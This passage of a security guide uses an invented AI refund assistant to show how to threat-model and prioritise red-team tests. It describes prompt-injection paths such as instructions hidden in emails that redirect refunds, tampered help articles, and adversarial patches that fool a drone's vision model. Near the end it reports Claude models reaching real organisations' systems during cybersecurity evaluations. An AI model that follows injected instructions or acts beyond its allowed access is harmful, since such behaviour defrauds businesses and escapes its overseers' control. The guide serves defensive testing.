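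In another attack, the intruders exploit a rule in the drone's programming. The drone automatically leaves its route to investigate anything ambiguous, so they create something ambiguous on one side of the base and enter on the other. Blue has no defence, so the attack succeeds. The drone is working as designed, and a stray dog could draw it away just as well. This illustrates a principle of STPA-Sec, that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent. Red-team testing isn't needed to confirm that the drone follows its own rule. Blue needs to change the rule or send a second drone to cover the gap, though Red had already thought of triggering investigations by two drones at the same time.

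The remaining attack uses adversarial patches, printed patterns designed to make an image classifier produce wrong results. The intruders wear them so that the vision model doesn't detect a person. Blue had considered two defences, training the model on such patterns and processing the images to weaken a patch's effect. The slides give the outcome as "Practical red teaming required."

The patch attack needs hands-on testing because neither side could settle the argument by reasoning. Whether a patch works depends on how the model responds to that pattern at a certain distance, angle and light, which a diagram cannot show. Blue's defences may fail, since Sinha and colleagues report that researchers have studied such attacks on image classifiers for over a decade and made little progress in resisting them. But the defences may be good enough for a camera 40 metres up. Testers can find out by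 photographing people with and without patches from the drone's usual height and counting how often the model misses them, first with Blue's defences switched off and then on.

After the discussion, much of the testers' preparation is done, because they know which loss is at stake, which command has to go wrong, what the attacker would carry and which defences to measure. The same is true of the refund assistant's first path, P1. The group can establish from the code that the refund function checks only the amount, but it needs repeated trials to measure how often the model obeys a hidden instruction.

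### What one run can support

The wargame was run once, on one imagined system. The slides describe no flights and no running software, so the outcomes appear to be judgements made on paper. Walsh and colleagues sort all 21 attacks into successful, partly successful and unsuccessful, with no category for unknown. They must therefore have put the patch attack, which needed practical testing, into one of the three, so the figure of 48% for attacks that succeeded at least partly is less certain than it looks.

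The same institute that teaches the method also designed the exercise, ran it and reported the results. The slides don't give the size of the teams, their experience or the hours they spent. A better test would give two Red teams the same facts and the same amount of time, have only one of them use STPA-Sec, and ask an outsider to judge both lists without knowing which team had used it.

*Cyber-Physical War Gaming* (2017) describes a planned exercise with a stronger way of judging outcomes. Hackers would attack a simulated company network and the industrial control system connected to it, while analysts defended them. A neutral White team would set up the systems, watch everything and score both sides. The researchers would then compare what the hackers did with the predictions of a security model. This would be much more expensive than a discussion, but it would show whether the hackers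 could stop the industrial process.

The slides seem to be the only public account of the drone wargame. An SEI webcast (2026) introduced STPA for AI systems a month later, but its published description doesn't mention the exercise.

### Separating attackers from defenders

We can conclude little about STPA-Sec in general from these numbers, but the arrangement of the teams is worth copying. In the refund assistant's half-day session, everyone looks at the same diagram and hears the same developer explain it. If the developer wrongly believes that the refund function checks order numbers, the whole room may come to believe it too. A separate Red team hasn't heard the explanation, and its work also produces a count of the attacks that the defenders missed, which the shared session can't provide.

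The invented retailer could do this in an afternoon. Red might be a tester, a payments-fraud specialist and someone from another department who has never worked on the assistant. They get the public help pages and anything else an ordinary customer can see. In another room, Blue, made up of the security engineer, a developer and someone from customer service, gets the full diagram. Blue hands in its list of expected attacks and defences before it sees Red's, because people who have seen an attack easily convince themselves that they had already thought of it.

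Red starts with the responsibilities of any refund service, which are to find out who is writing, match the person to an order, decide whether the claim is genuine, pay the right person once, and pass difficult cases to a human. When the teams meet, Blue points to the part of the system that carries out each one. In the drone wargame, some part of the system carried out each responsibility. The refund assistant has no part that reliably matches the sender to the order, which is a finding even before Red describes an attack.

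Red's scouting list can also give testers their first day's work. An outsider who wanted to stay under the approval limit would first have to discover that it exists, perhaps by making honest claims of different sizes and noting which ones took longer to answer. Red only writes this down, without sending any claims. The retailer can then ask whether anyone would notice a customer doing it.

Someone who belongs to neither team should judge the outcomes, and the scoresheet should have a fourth box for "nobody knows". For every attack marked as failed, the judge records which control stops it and where that control is. This takes longer than a show of hands, but it would have raised the question about the AprilTags.

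A Red team that sees only the public pages will miss attacks by the temporary worker who can edit help articles, because that worker knows things no customer does. Red could play a second round with a new employee's view of the system. If there is time for only one round, I would have Red play the outsider, since the shared session already includes people who know the system from the inside.

### Other uses of STPA on AI systems

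*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses a calendar agent as its example, which is the published case closest to the refund assistant. The agent resolves calendar conflicts and has three tools, for listing events, changing them and sending emails. When a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting, the agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues the reason by email.

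This example involves no attacker. Doshi and colleagues find the hazard by listing everyone the agent affects, writing down what each person values, and reversing each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so a leak is a loss. The user's colleagues value prompt notice, so a late email is also a loss. Doshi and colleagues turn the losses that matter into requirements, and the requirements into rules that software can check. For example, an email must not contain anything that should be kept private from its recipient, and the agent must email each attendee once immediately after every change to an event. A program outside the agent would check each tool call against these rules before the call runs.

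Doshi and colleagues tested the idea with a formal model, a logical description of the design that a computer can search for violations. The search quickly found ways to leak private data when the model left out the rules. Once the rules were added, it found none among the sequences of steps it covered, and the agent could still reschedule events. The result depends on every piece of data being correctly labeled for how private it is, and the researchers had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a live agent. For the refund assistant, the equivalent rule would be that a reply may contain an address only if the order belongs to the sender. This rule would block the leak in P3 whether the cause was a trick or a mistake, and testers would have an exact claim to try to disprove.

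Other work includes more of the organization in the diagram. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, argue that studying training data or models separately misses hazards that come from their interactions and from the way a company develops its products. Crombie (2025) applied STPA to a language-processing system and identified 13 control structures, with an overall diagram that includes line managers and the people who select and train the tool. A similarly broad diagram for the retailer would include the manager who decides when to raise the refund limit, and the group could ask what information that manager sees before deciding.

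Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, apply the approach to protecting an AI data centre from a hostile state. They consider goals and losses before threats, and use the analysis to guide design choices rather than to assess a finished design. This is difficult for a retailer whose assistant is already live, but the retailer could do it for the next version.

Some teams will want a language model to do the laborious parts of the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and finds hazards in the tool itself. A report can go out with unresolved errors, and someone who tampers with the system description can steer the analysis. A fraudster is unlikely to tamper with the description for 200 euros, but the temporary worker might have access to the folder where it is stored.

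### What each method tends to miss

Checking a design one component at a time, for example by asking the STRIDE questions at each trust boundary, would probably miss both the diverted drone and the ten-parcel fraud, since no single part goes wrong in either. It can also produce a long list of faults without showing which ones would do harm. Tuma's *Finding security threats that matter* compared ordinary STRIDE with a version that concentrates on the critical parts of a design, in two industrial case studies. In the same amount of time, participants found the same number of threats with both, but twice as many high-priority ones with the focused version. That version isn't STPA-Sec, so the result only indirectly supports starting with losses.

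STPA-Sec tends to miss theft of information. Yu and colleagues cite a study by Schmittner, Ma and Puschner, which found that the method leaves out data exchanges not directly connected to controlling a process and doesn't cover confidentiality well. The counterfeit attachment reader in P4 could send every customer's photograph to a stranger while all the assistant's commands remained correct. A backup of the order records wouldn't appear in the control structure, because it controls nothing. The drone teams did list the loss of sensitive information and the hazard of an insecure channel, so analysts who think of confidentiality at the start can include it. They still need a data-flow diagram to find everywhere the information is stored.

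Yu and colleagues built a version of the method around data flows and tried it on a system that unlocks a car by Bluetooth. Using this version, they found more information-related problems than with the original, but they had designed the new version and did both analyses themselves. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen recommend combining STPA-Sec with a threat model based on data flows.

For the refund assistant, combining them takes little extra time. *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (2017) describes a meeting in which stakeholders name a system's mission and its unacceptable outcomes, and analysts then work out most of the hazards on their own. The retailer could collect losses by email from the sponsor, the lawyers and customer service in the week before the session. The facilitator then picks the two stories from that list, and the security engineer works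 alone through the unsafe control actions for the refund function and the approval queue, a table of only eight cells (two commands by four questions). The group still spends its 50 minutes on the trust boundaries, where it is more likely to notice the attachment reader.

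## Deciding which attack paths to test first

The attack-path register for the invented refund assistant lists six paths and has no priority column. Ranking the paths by danger would give a sensible order for repairs but a poor one for tests. For example, P3, the overly broad database access, is probably the most dangerous path, but it can be repaired without being tested first. The working group should therefore decide which paths need a test and rank only those.

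### Four outcomes

The group first asks whether someone could settle the matter by reading a record or asking a supplier. If not, it asks whether the retailer would do the same thing whatever a test showed. The answers lead to one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Rule | Example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Look up or ask | Someone can find the answer in code, settings, logs or a contract, or get it from a supplier, for less than a test would cost | P5: search last quarter's refunds. P6: read the approval queue's log |
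| Fix without testing | The retailer would make the repair even if testers couldn't get the attack to work, or the repair costs less than the test | P3: restrict the account. P2: add a review step for help articles |
| Accept and record | The retailer would leave the path open even if testers proved that the attack works, and only the retailer would lose by it | Customers who falsely report damage to items under 30 euros |
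| Test | Nobody can look up the answer, and the retailer would act differently depending on the result | P1: does the model obey instructions hidden in emails? |

One path can need more than one of these. P1 depends on the model following instructions in hidden text and on the payment service accepting a new card. The retailer can email the payment company to ask about the card. If refunds go only to the original card, P1 fails as written and doesn't need a test. If new cards are accepted, only the question about the model remains, and the retailer can't answer it from documents. It therefore makes sense to sort the assumptions before the paths.

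The false damage claims go in the "accept" row because everyone already knows the attack works. Demanding photographs for cheap items would annoy honest customers and might cost more than the fraud. P3 could never go in that row, because customers would bear most of the harm.

Sometimes a test is worth running even when the security engineer is already sure of the result. If the sponsor won't pay for a repair until someone demonstrates the attack, the demonstration changes a decision, so the attack belongs in the "test" row. A contract or regulator may also require a test regardless of what the group expects to learn.

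### Likelihood times impact

Many teams skip the sorting and score every path instead. The most common method is to rate each path's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiply the two, and look up the product on a coloured grid called a risk matrix. P3 might score 20 (5 × 4) and P1 might score 12 (3 × 4).

These ratings are ordinal, meaning they give only an order, so a 4 isn't necessarily twice as much as a 2. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that multiplying ordinal ratings is meaningless, though people do it when the ratings are written as 3 and 2 instead of "high" and "moderate". Suppose a likelihood of 4 means about 50 times a year and a 2 means once in ten years, while an impact of 2 means a loss of 1,000 euros and a 4 means 100,000. A path with likelihood 4 and impact 2 scores 8, as does one with likelihood 2 and impact 4, but the first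 costs about 50,000 euros a year and the second 10,000.

A matrix can also reverse the true order of two risks. Krisper retells an example from the risk analyst Tony Cox, which uses a US military safety standard. One fault leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but a single ounce counts as negligible, so the small leak comes out as a medium risk and the large one as high. Over a week, the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds, more than five times the large one. P5 has a similar problem because it involves many refunds just under the limit.

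Krisper describes other difficulties with scoring. Raters avoid the ends of a scale, so five levels can shrink to three in practice. Categories can also have vague borders. In a car safety standard, one level means "a few times a year" and the next "once a month or more", so a situation that arises six times a year could go in either. Some engineering methods multiply in a third rating for how easily someone would detect the fault, so an easily detected fault scores lower even though it is no less harmful. Detection does matter for a repeated fraud, because it limits how many refunds go out, but it belongs in the estimate of the loss.

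Cox (2008) noted in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that little research had rigorously checked whether risk matrices improve decisions, even though they were popular in fields from counterterrorism to road building.

Defenders of the matrix mostly value it as an aid to conversation. Talbot (2018) accepts that matrices have many limitations and can mislead in inexperienced or biased hands, but argues that they keep a workshop on track, bring some consistency and prompt discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating. Elsewhere, he replies that the critics' findings concern a poorly defined matrix considered apart from the information that goes into it. This is a fair point about some of the examples. The fuel leak would be harder to misplace if each level stood for a stated range of euros and a stated number of events a year. But a group that can state those ranges has already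 done most of the estimating in euros, and it loses information by converting the estimates back into a 3 or a 4. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk-management software, objects that the time people spend arguing over a 3 or a 4 would be better spent on scenarios and on checking that the important controls work, which seems right for a half-day session.

Krisper prefers estimates in real units, with ranges. His research group is building a tool that works this way, so he isn't a neutral judge. He acknowledges that such estimates share some faults with matrices. Neither method will reveal a risk that nobody thought of.

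### CVSS and OWASP's score for AI agents

Security teams often bring a different score, from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An analyst answers fixed questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over the internet, whether the attacker needs an account, and how much damage an attack could do to the system and others connected to it. A calculator turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores of 9 and above are critical, 7 to 8.9 high, and 4 to 6.9 medium. Anything below 4 is low.

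CVSS is useful for deciding which known flaws to repair, but its base score doesn't account for how much money passes through the system. It also describes flaws that exist, while much of the refund assistant's register lists possible flaws that nobody has checked.

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adapts CVSS to agents. OWASP released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and Spektion, a security vendor, still gave 0.8 as the version in the middle of the year. The idea is that the same flaw does more damage in an agent that can act by itself. Assessors give 0, 0.5 or 1 to each of ten traits, including autonomy, access to tools, long-term memory and the ability to change its own configuration. The total then closes part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

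AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × traits ÷ 10 × threat) × mitigation

The threat value is 1 if attackers already use the technique, 0.97 by default and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation value runs from 1 for weak defences to 0.67 for strong ones. In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant. The flaw scores only 2.1 on CVSS, but the assistant's traits add up to 6.5, so the final score is 7.1, which is high.

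OWASP advises restricting the agent after a jump like this one, because patching the flaw won't help much when the agent's traits account for most of the score. For the refund assistant, that would mean a lower refund limit or less access to orders.

AIVSS works less well for ranking paths within one system, because most of its ten traits belong to the assistant and would score about the same for all six paths. If the assistant's traits added up to 5.5, flaws with CVSS scores of 3 and 8 would end up at 6.7 and 9.1, less than half as far apart. OWASP's ten worked examples have CVSS scores between 2.1 and 9.4 and final scores between 7.1 and 10.0, seven of them critical. The high scores are expected because the examples are severe scenarios with no defences in place. But OWASP also tells assessors to treat scores in the same band as equal, so the seven critical findings would tie.

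OWASP warns against averaging its scores because they are ordinal, but its own formula adds to and multiplies a CVSS score, which is also ordinal. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, a community tool, avoids this problem by sorting CVSS scores into groups. OWASP is also working on decision trees, using a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, that lead to an action instead of a number, which is closer to the four outcomes above.

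According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a rating for jailbreaks that adds severity and likelihood scores. The Forum advises against relying on the draft until it has considered comments.

OWASP suggests using a system's risk class to decide whether it needs extra red-teaming, with deeper review for higher risks. That makes sense for choosing between systems, since the retailer should examine the refund assistant more closely than a tool that tidies meeting notes. Within one system, testers following the same rule would go to P3 and confirm what the developers already know.

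### What a test is worth

A test is worth paying for when its result could change a decision, and simple arithmetic shows how much it is worth. Let p be the probability that the attack works. Let L be the retailer's expected loss over the next year if the attack works and the path stays open, allowing for the chance that nobody tries it. Let C be the cost of a full fix, with C smaller than L.

Without a test, the retailer can leave the path open and expect to lose pL, or it can pay C. It will choose whichever is cheaper, so its expected cost is min(pL, C), meaning the smaller of the two. Now suppose a perfect test, which always gives the right answer. The retailer pays for the fix only if the attack works, so its expected cost falls to pC. The value of the test is the difference:

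value of a perfect test = min(pL, C) − pC

In this example, three of the paths each have a loss of 1,000,000 euros and a fix that costs 200,000 euros. These figures are invented, and they are the same for every path so that only p varies.

- P1 (hidden instructions) has p = 0.20. Leaving it open would cost 200,000 on average, and so would fixing it. With a test, the retailer pays 200,000 one time in five, or 40,000 on average. The test is worth 160,000.
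- P3 (database access) has p = 0.95. Leaving it open would cost 950,000 on average, so without a test the retailer pays 200,000 for the fix. With a test it pays 190,000 on average. The test is worth 10,000, which comes entirely from the 5% chance of avoiding a needless repair.
- P4 (a counterfeit model) has p = 0.02, because the group doubts that a developer would install a file from a lookalike publisher. Without a test the retailer would leave the path open and expect to lose 20,000. With one it would spend 4,000 on average. The test is worth 16,000.

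P3 has the highest expected loss, followed by P1 and then P4, so the retailer should fix P3 first. It should test the paths in the order P1, P4, P3, though, because that is how they rank by the value of testing.

Testing is most valuable when p equals C divided by L, here one in five, because the retailer then has no reason to prefer fixing the path over leaving it. P1 has exactly this p, which makes its lead look larger than it would if p were higher or lower.

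The formula also justifies two of the sorting rules. A test can never be worth more than the fix costs, so if a fix is cheaper than its test, the retailer should make the fix without testing. Restricting P3's account might cost only 5,000 euros, in which case the test would be worth 250. If the loss is smaller than the cost of the fix, the test is worth nothing, since the retailer wouldn't buy the fix even if the test attack succeeded. In the earlier rehearsal scenario, the assistant paid out 40,000 euros over a weekend. If that were the most P1 could cost, a 200,000-euro fix would make no sense, and the group should look for a cheaper control or accept the risk.

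The retailer still has to compare the value with the cost of the test. If testers' time is short, it can divide the value by the days needed. If P1 takes eight days to test and P4 takes half a day, P1 is worth 20,000 euros a day and P4 32,000, so it would be reasonable to test P4 on the first morning.

### Tests that miss things, and the cost of waiting

Real tests miss some flaws. Suppose a test finds a working attack only 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm. For P1, the chance that the attack works and the testers find it is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14, which adds 28,000 to the expected cost for the fix. The chance that the attack works but the testers miss it is 0.06. The retailer then leaves the path open, which adds an expected loss of 60,000. The total is 88,000, compared with 200,000 without any test, so the value of testing P1 falls from 160,000 with a perfect test to 112,000.

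| Path | p | Expected loss if left open | Value of a perfect test | Value of a test that finds 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | 0.95 | 950,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| P1 | 0.20 | 200,000 | 160,000 | 112,000 |
| P4 | 0.02 | 20,000 | 16,000 | 11,200 |

P3's test now has no value, because the retailer would restrict the account whatever the result. Even if the testers failed to get the attack to work, there would still be an 85% chance that it does. A test of the restricted account would have its own p, the chance that the restriction doesn't work.

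A path also stays open while the retailer waits for test results. If the yearly loss is spread evenly, each week of waiting costs about 18,000 euros on average for P3, which is more than even a perfect test could save. For P1, each week costs about 3,800 euros, so a few weeks' wait is tolerable, and the retailer could lower the refund limit in the meantime.

The arithmetic treats a loss of a million euros as exactly ten times as bad as a loss of 100,000, which is wrong for a company that a million would bankrupt. It counts only the decision about the path under test, although testers often notice other problems along the way. It also doesn't fairly value harm to customers, so a path like P3 shouldn't wait for a calculation.

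### Where the estimates come from

The numbers can come from history or from experts, as von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) point out in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*. AI security is too new to have much history, but the retailer's records of past refunds, disputed payments and fraud can support an estimate of L even if nobody has ever tricked the assistant. It helps to build L from parts that different people know. For P1, these are the size of a refund, the number that could go out before someone noticed, and the chance that anyone tries within the year. Reaching a million euros would take more than 5,000 refunds of 190 euros, so the group should ask whether the finance team could miss that many.

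C needs similar care because it depends on which link in the path the retailer repairs. Nobody can supply a model that never follows a stranger's instructions, so a "full fix" for P1 has to mean changes around the model, such as allowing refunds only to the original card. Sinha and colleagues recommend layering such defences to make attacks more expensive. If the best available repair prevents only part of the loss, the group should replace L with the part it prevents. A repair that stops 80% of P1's losses reduces the value of a perfect test from 160,000 to 120,000.

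The people who will sell the tests can help with these estimates, but the retailer shouldn't let them supply p by themselves.

### When people disagree

Anchoring is the main hazard when a group estimates aloud. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel and then asked participants what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Since even a random number shifted people's answers, a confident "about 5%" from the lead developer can probably shift a group's estimates too.

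As with the attack cards, everyone should write down p for each path before anyone speaks. The facilitator reveals all the numbers together, asks the people with the highest and lowest estimates to explain them, and then lets everyone revise once. The group uses the median of the revised numbers and keeps the originals.

Large disagreements often arise because people interpret the question differently. Suppose the developer gives P1 a 5% chance of working and a tester gives it 60%. The developer may be thinking of one email, and the tester of a thousand. The group can settle this by defining "works" as succeeding more often than the rate the sponsor agreed was tolerable. If the disagreement comes from a fact that only one person knows, such as a log entry, the group moves the path back to "look up or ask".

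Some disagreement will remain, but it doesn't always matter. With the invented costs, the decision changes at 20%, so the facilitator can ask whether the chance is above or below that instead of for a precise figure. If one person says 40% and another says 90%, both would fix the path. If they say 5% and 60%, one would leave it open and the other would fix it, and a test is a much better way to settle that than deferring to the more senior person.

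### Showing a range

The register should carry a low, a best and a high estimate, because a single number hides how unsure the group was. In the tool that von der Assen and colleagues built, an expert enters best-case and worst-case losses, a range for the number of incidents, and a level of confidence in each. The software simulates 100,000 outcomes and reports an optimistic, an expected and a pessimistic loss, with a curve showing the chance of losing more than any given sum. They evaluated whether people could use the tool to build threat models and discuss risks, so the results don't show that the loss estimates were accurate. If the inputs are guesses, running 100,000 simulations can also make the output look more like a measurement than it is.

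For six paths, a small table is enough. The ranges for p are again invented.

| Path | Low, best and high p | Value of a perfect test at each |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.05, 0.20, 0.50 | 40,000; 160,000; 100,000 |
| P4 | 0.005, 0.02, 0.10 | 4,000; 16,000; 80,000 |
| P3 | 0.80, 0.95, 0.99 | 40,000; 10,000; 2,000 |

Testing P1 is most valuable at the group's best estimate and less valuable at both ends of the range, so calculating the value only at the ends would underrate the test. P1 should almost certainly come first, since it falls behind P4 only if the group has greatly overestimated P1's value and underestimated P4's. The order of P4 and P3 is much less certain. Showing the sponsor this table instead of a ranked list lets them see which part of the order is firm.

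The estimates also need a date, because the order can change when the business changes. If the planned rise in the refund limit made every loss five times larger, perfect tests of P1 and P3 would still be worth 160,000 and 10,000, but the value of testing P4 would rise from 16,000 to 96,000.

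## Turning the list into a red-team programme

P1, the instruction hidden in a customer's email, ranks first among the invented refund assistant's attack paths. A tester given only that line from the register could waste a week attacking an old copy of the assistant, so the working group turns the entry into a test brief, a one-page order for a red-team test.

### A test brief for P1

The brief below supposes that the payment company has confirmed that its service accepts new cards.

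| Part of the brief | P1 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim | Someone who can only send email can make the assistant pay a refund to a card that didn't pay for the order |
| Attacker | The outside fraudster at OC1, with many email addresses and no account inside the company |
| Access given | A test inbox, the public help pages, the system prompt and the test system's logs |
| Environment | A copy of the assistant with the live model version, prompt, tools and settings; invented customers; a simulated payment service; outgoing connections only to the model supplier |
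| Methods allowed | Instructions in email text and photographs, in English, German and Polish, in single emails and in exchanges of up to ten |
| Limits | No messages to real customers or staff; no attacks on the supplier's or the payment company's own systems; no flooding |
| Stop conditions | Real personal data appears, the test system reaches anything outside the agreed list, or the supplier objects. Testers then stop and phone the head of security |
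| Measure of success | The simulated payment service receives an order to pay the wrong card. The attack "works" if any wording does this more than once in 1,000 emails |
| Trials | 40 wordings, 59 emails each; then the five most promising wordings, 3,000 emails each |
| Time | Eight tester-days, or fewer if the attack works early |
| If it works | Refunds go only to the original card, enforced in code, before the refund limit rises |
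| If it doesn't | The path stays open on the register, and the tests run again after every model change |
| Owner of the fix | The application lead, who has four weeks |

The testers get the system prompt because they have eight days, while a fraudster can spend months learning how the assistant behaves. Testers without it would better show how much a newcomer can discover, but the retailer would be paying them to find out things it already knows.

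Testers count successes at the payment service because the assistant's replies may not match its actions. The model might write "your refund is on its way" without requesting one, or request one without mentioning it. OWASP AI Exchange recommends this kind of check for attacks that trigger actions. It also advises confirming first that the controls work under normal conditions, so the testers start with 50 honest emails. These can reveal a bug that sends honest refunds to the wrong card, which would otherwise look like a successful attack. Testers send the emails through the test inbox instead of straight to the model so that any filters can catch them.

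The two rows about results record the decision that the test could change.

### The 2024 question bank

Many early exercises had no such document. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six publicly reported exercises on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude. Their goals and methods varied widely, and most had broad threat models, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. In response, the paper proposes a bank of questions to ask before, during and after a red-teaming exercise.

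The P1 brief answers most of the questions for the first two phases, such as which version the testers will attack, which vulnerability they are looking for, what level of risk is acceptable and whether the testers' resources resemble the attacker's. It doesn't cover the testers' possible blind spots or their incentives to contribute, which Feffer and colleagues also ask about. Blind spots matter here because the brief includes tests in Polish, and incentives matter because testers paid per finding would be tempted to submit 20 versions of the same trick. The question bank also includes who will see the report and how the organisation will judge whether the repair worked. The retailer should add a line to the brief for each of these questions.

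Their question bank has no questions about when testers should stop or what else the system under test can reach. That was easier to overlook in 2024, when most of the exercises they studied tested what a model would write. It's a serious gap when testing an agent that sends emails and moves money.

### How many attempts are enough

Because the model's output varies, one failed attempt proves little. If an attack succeeds at a fixed rate r and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a rate of 5% and 59 attempts, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Testers who send 59 emails without a success can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that this attack succeeds less than about 5% of the time.

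That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the same test would usually miss an attack that works 1% of the time, and someone who tries such an attack 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The invented sponsor set the limit at one in 1,000 because a fraudster who needed a thousand strange emails for each refund would probably attract attention. Ruling out lower success rates takes many more test emails.

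| Rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Emails that must all fail |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The brief specifies 59 emails per wording for a first screening and about 3,000 for each wording that came closest to succeeding, for example by getting the model to open somebody else's order. The total is 17,360 emails. At an invented price of two cents each, they would cost about 350 euros, so the testers' time is the expensive part of the test.

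Testers have to fix the number of emails in advance. If one of the 59 succeeds, they can't keep sending more until the rate looks acceptable. To allow for one success and still claim a rate below 5%, they would have had to plan for 93 emails. The emails also have to differ in small details, such as the customer's name and the item. If the supplier's settings make the model's output nearly repeatable, sending the same email 59 times is hardly more informative than sending it once.

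The 5% and 63% figures both describe a fixed attack with a fixed success rate, so neither limits what an attacker who adapts can do. A real fraudster reads the replies, drops the wordings that fail, improves the ones that got partway and sends more emails like the ones that work, so the success rate climbs. The testers may have shown that 40 wordings rarely work, but the forty-first could work half the time, and sending the first 40 more often would never reveal it. Screening can also miss wordings that sometimes work. If all 40 had a true success rate of 5%, about two of them would probably get through 59 emails each without a success.

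Testers should therefore spend much of the eight days adapting as a fraudster would, and report their effort as well as the attack success rate. "Two people who had the system prompt found nothing in eight days" is a modest but useful claim. A firmer guarantee requires a limit outside the model, such as allowing refunds only to the original card.

### OWASP's four areas and eight phases

P1 is one brief, and a programme needs several. OWASP's 2025 guide divides the work into four areas: model evaluation, implementation testing, infrastructure assessment and runtime behaviour analysis. The refund assistant's register has entries in all four. Whether the model obeys a hidden instruction is a matter for model evaluation, and P3's missing check on who owns an order is an implementation fault. P4 falls under infrastructure because it depends on whether a server can reach unfamiliar addresses,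 and P6 falls under runtime behaviour because it depends on what tired reviewers do while the system is running.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October after public comment, is the better document to plan from because it puts the work in order, in eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust described each phase in July from the draft, so details may have changed. The phases might look like this for the refund assistant.

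| Phase | For the refund assistant (invented) |
|---|---|
| Planning | Briefs, written permission and test accounts |
| Reconnaissance | Testers learn what they can from replies, such as which company's model is answering |
| Attack surface mapping | Testers draw their own map of the system |
| Exploitation | Testers send P1's emails |
| Persistence | Testers check whether a false statement saved in the customer notes still affects decisions a week later |
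| Impact assessment | Testers estimate how many refunds could go out before anyone noticed |
| Reporting | Testers give success rates and the emails behind them |
| Remediation | Developers make the repair, add an alert for the attack and keep the test for future releases |

The register has a gap in the persistence phase. The preparers listed long-term memory as an entry point, but none of the six paths uses the customer notes to carry an attack from one conversation to the next. The security engineer should write a brief for an attack that does.

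The working group has already done the planning and one version of the mapping. The testers should still map the system from the outside before they see the group's diagram, as Red did in the drone wargame. If their map shows a connection missing from the diagram, the retailer learns about it before anyone sends an attack. The outside mapping takes perhaps a day, and a retailer in a hurry could skip it for a small system.

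### Reporting what nobody tested

A report with no serious findings can mean that the system is sound or that the testers looked at very little of it. So that readers can tell which, OWASP AI Exchange advises teams to set minimum coverage beforehand, meaning which layers of the system they will test, how deeply and with how many attacks. Anything they don't test goes into the report as a finding. For the refund assistant, that part of the report could look like this.

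| Not tested (invented) | Reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | No path in the register used it | Security engineer writes a brief |
| Tampered help articles (P2) | The retailer added a review step without testing the attack | Customer service manager tries to publish an edit without review |
| Emails in Turkish and Arabic | No tester reads them | Product owner finds a tester or limits the assistant to tested languages |
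| Poisoned training data | The retailer hasn't trained on past emails | Working group reopens the question before training starts |
| Attacks by a state | The retailer couldn't afford to defend against them | Sponsor confirms this in writing each year |

An outside testing firm may resist such a table, since a list of gaps looks like unfinished work. The retailer can ask for it in the contract. In its buyer's guide for this market, OWASP treats claims of complete coverage as a warning sign, according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026). OWASP also warns against firms that present stock collections of jailbreak prompts as their own, and firms that examine only what a model writes and ignore the tools it calls.

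### The test environment belongs on the map

The test copy of the assistant can itself do damage. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations while being tested on their hacking ability. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration involving an outside testing partner had left a connection open. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, and a search of roughly 481 million transcripts turned up no others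 as severe. Anthropic reported that the same partner had built all four evaluations.

"No internet access" was written in the prompt, but nothing enforced it. People preparing an attack map would have marked this fault in the last column of the permission table if they had drawn one for the test environment. Anthropic's remedies included closer monitoring of the transcripts and stricter checks on partners' infrastructure, and Hamit quotes the company as approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible attitude for any buyer of tests, since each party can easily assume that the other has checked the connection.

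The invented retailer should therefore add the test copy to its data-flow diagram, with an owner and its own trust boundaries. The assistant can send email to any address, the link to the courier's agent may be the real one, and a developer may have copied the live payment key. Before the test, the security engineer tries each connection from inside the test copy and confirms that only the one to the model supplier works. The invented customers need email addresses on a domain that the retailer owns, because a made-up address may belong to a real person. Someone should read the logs daily during the test and repeat the connection checks whenever the configuration changes.

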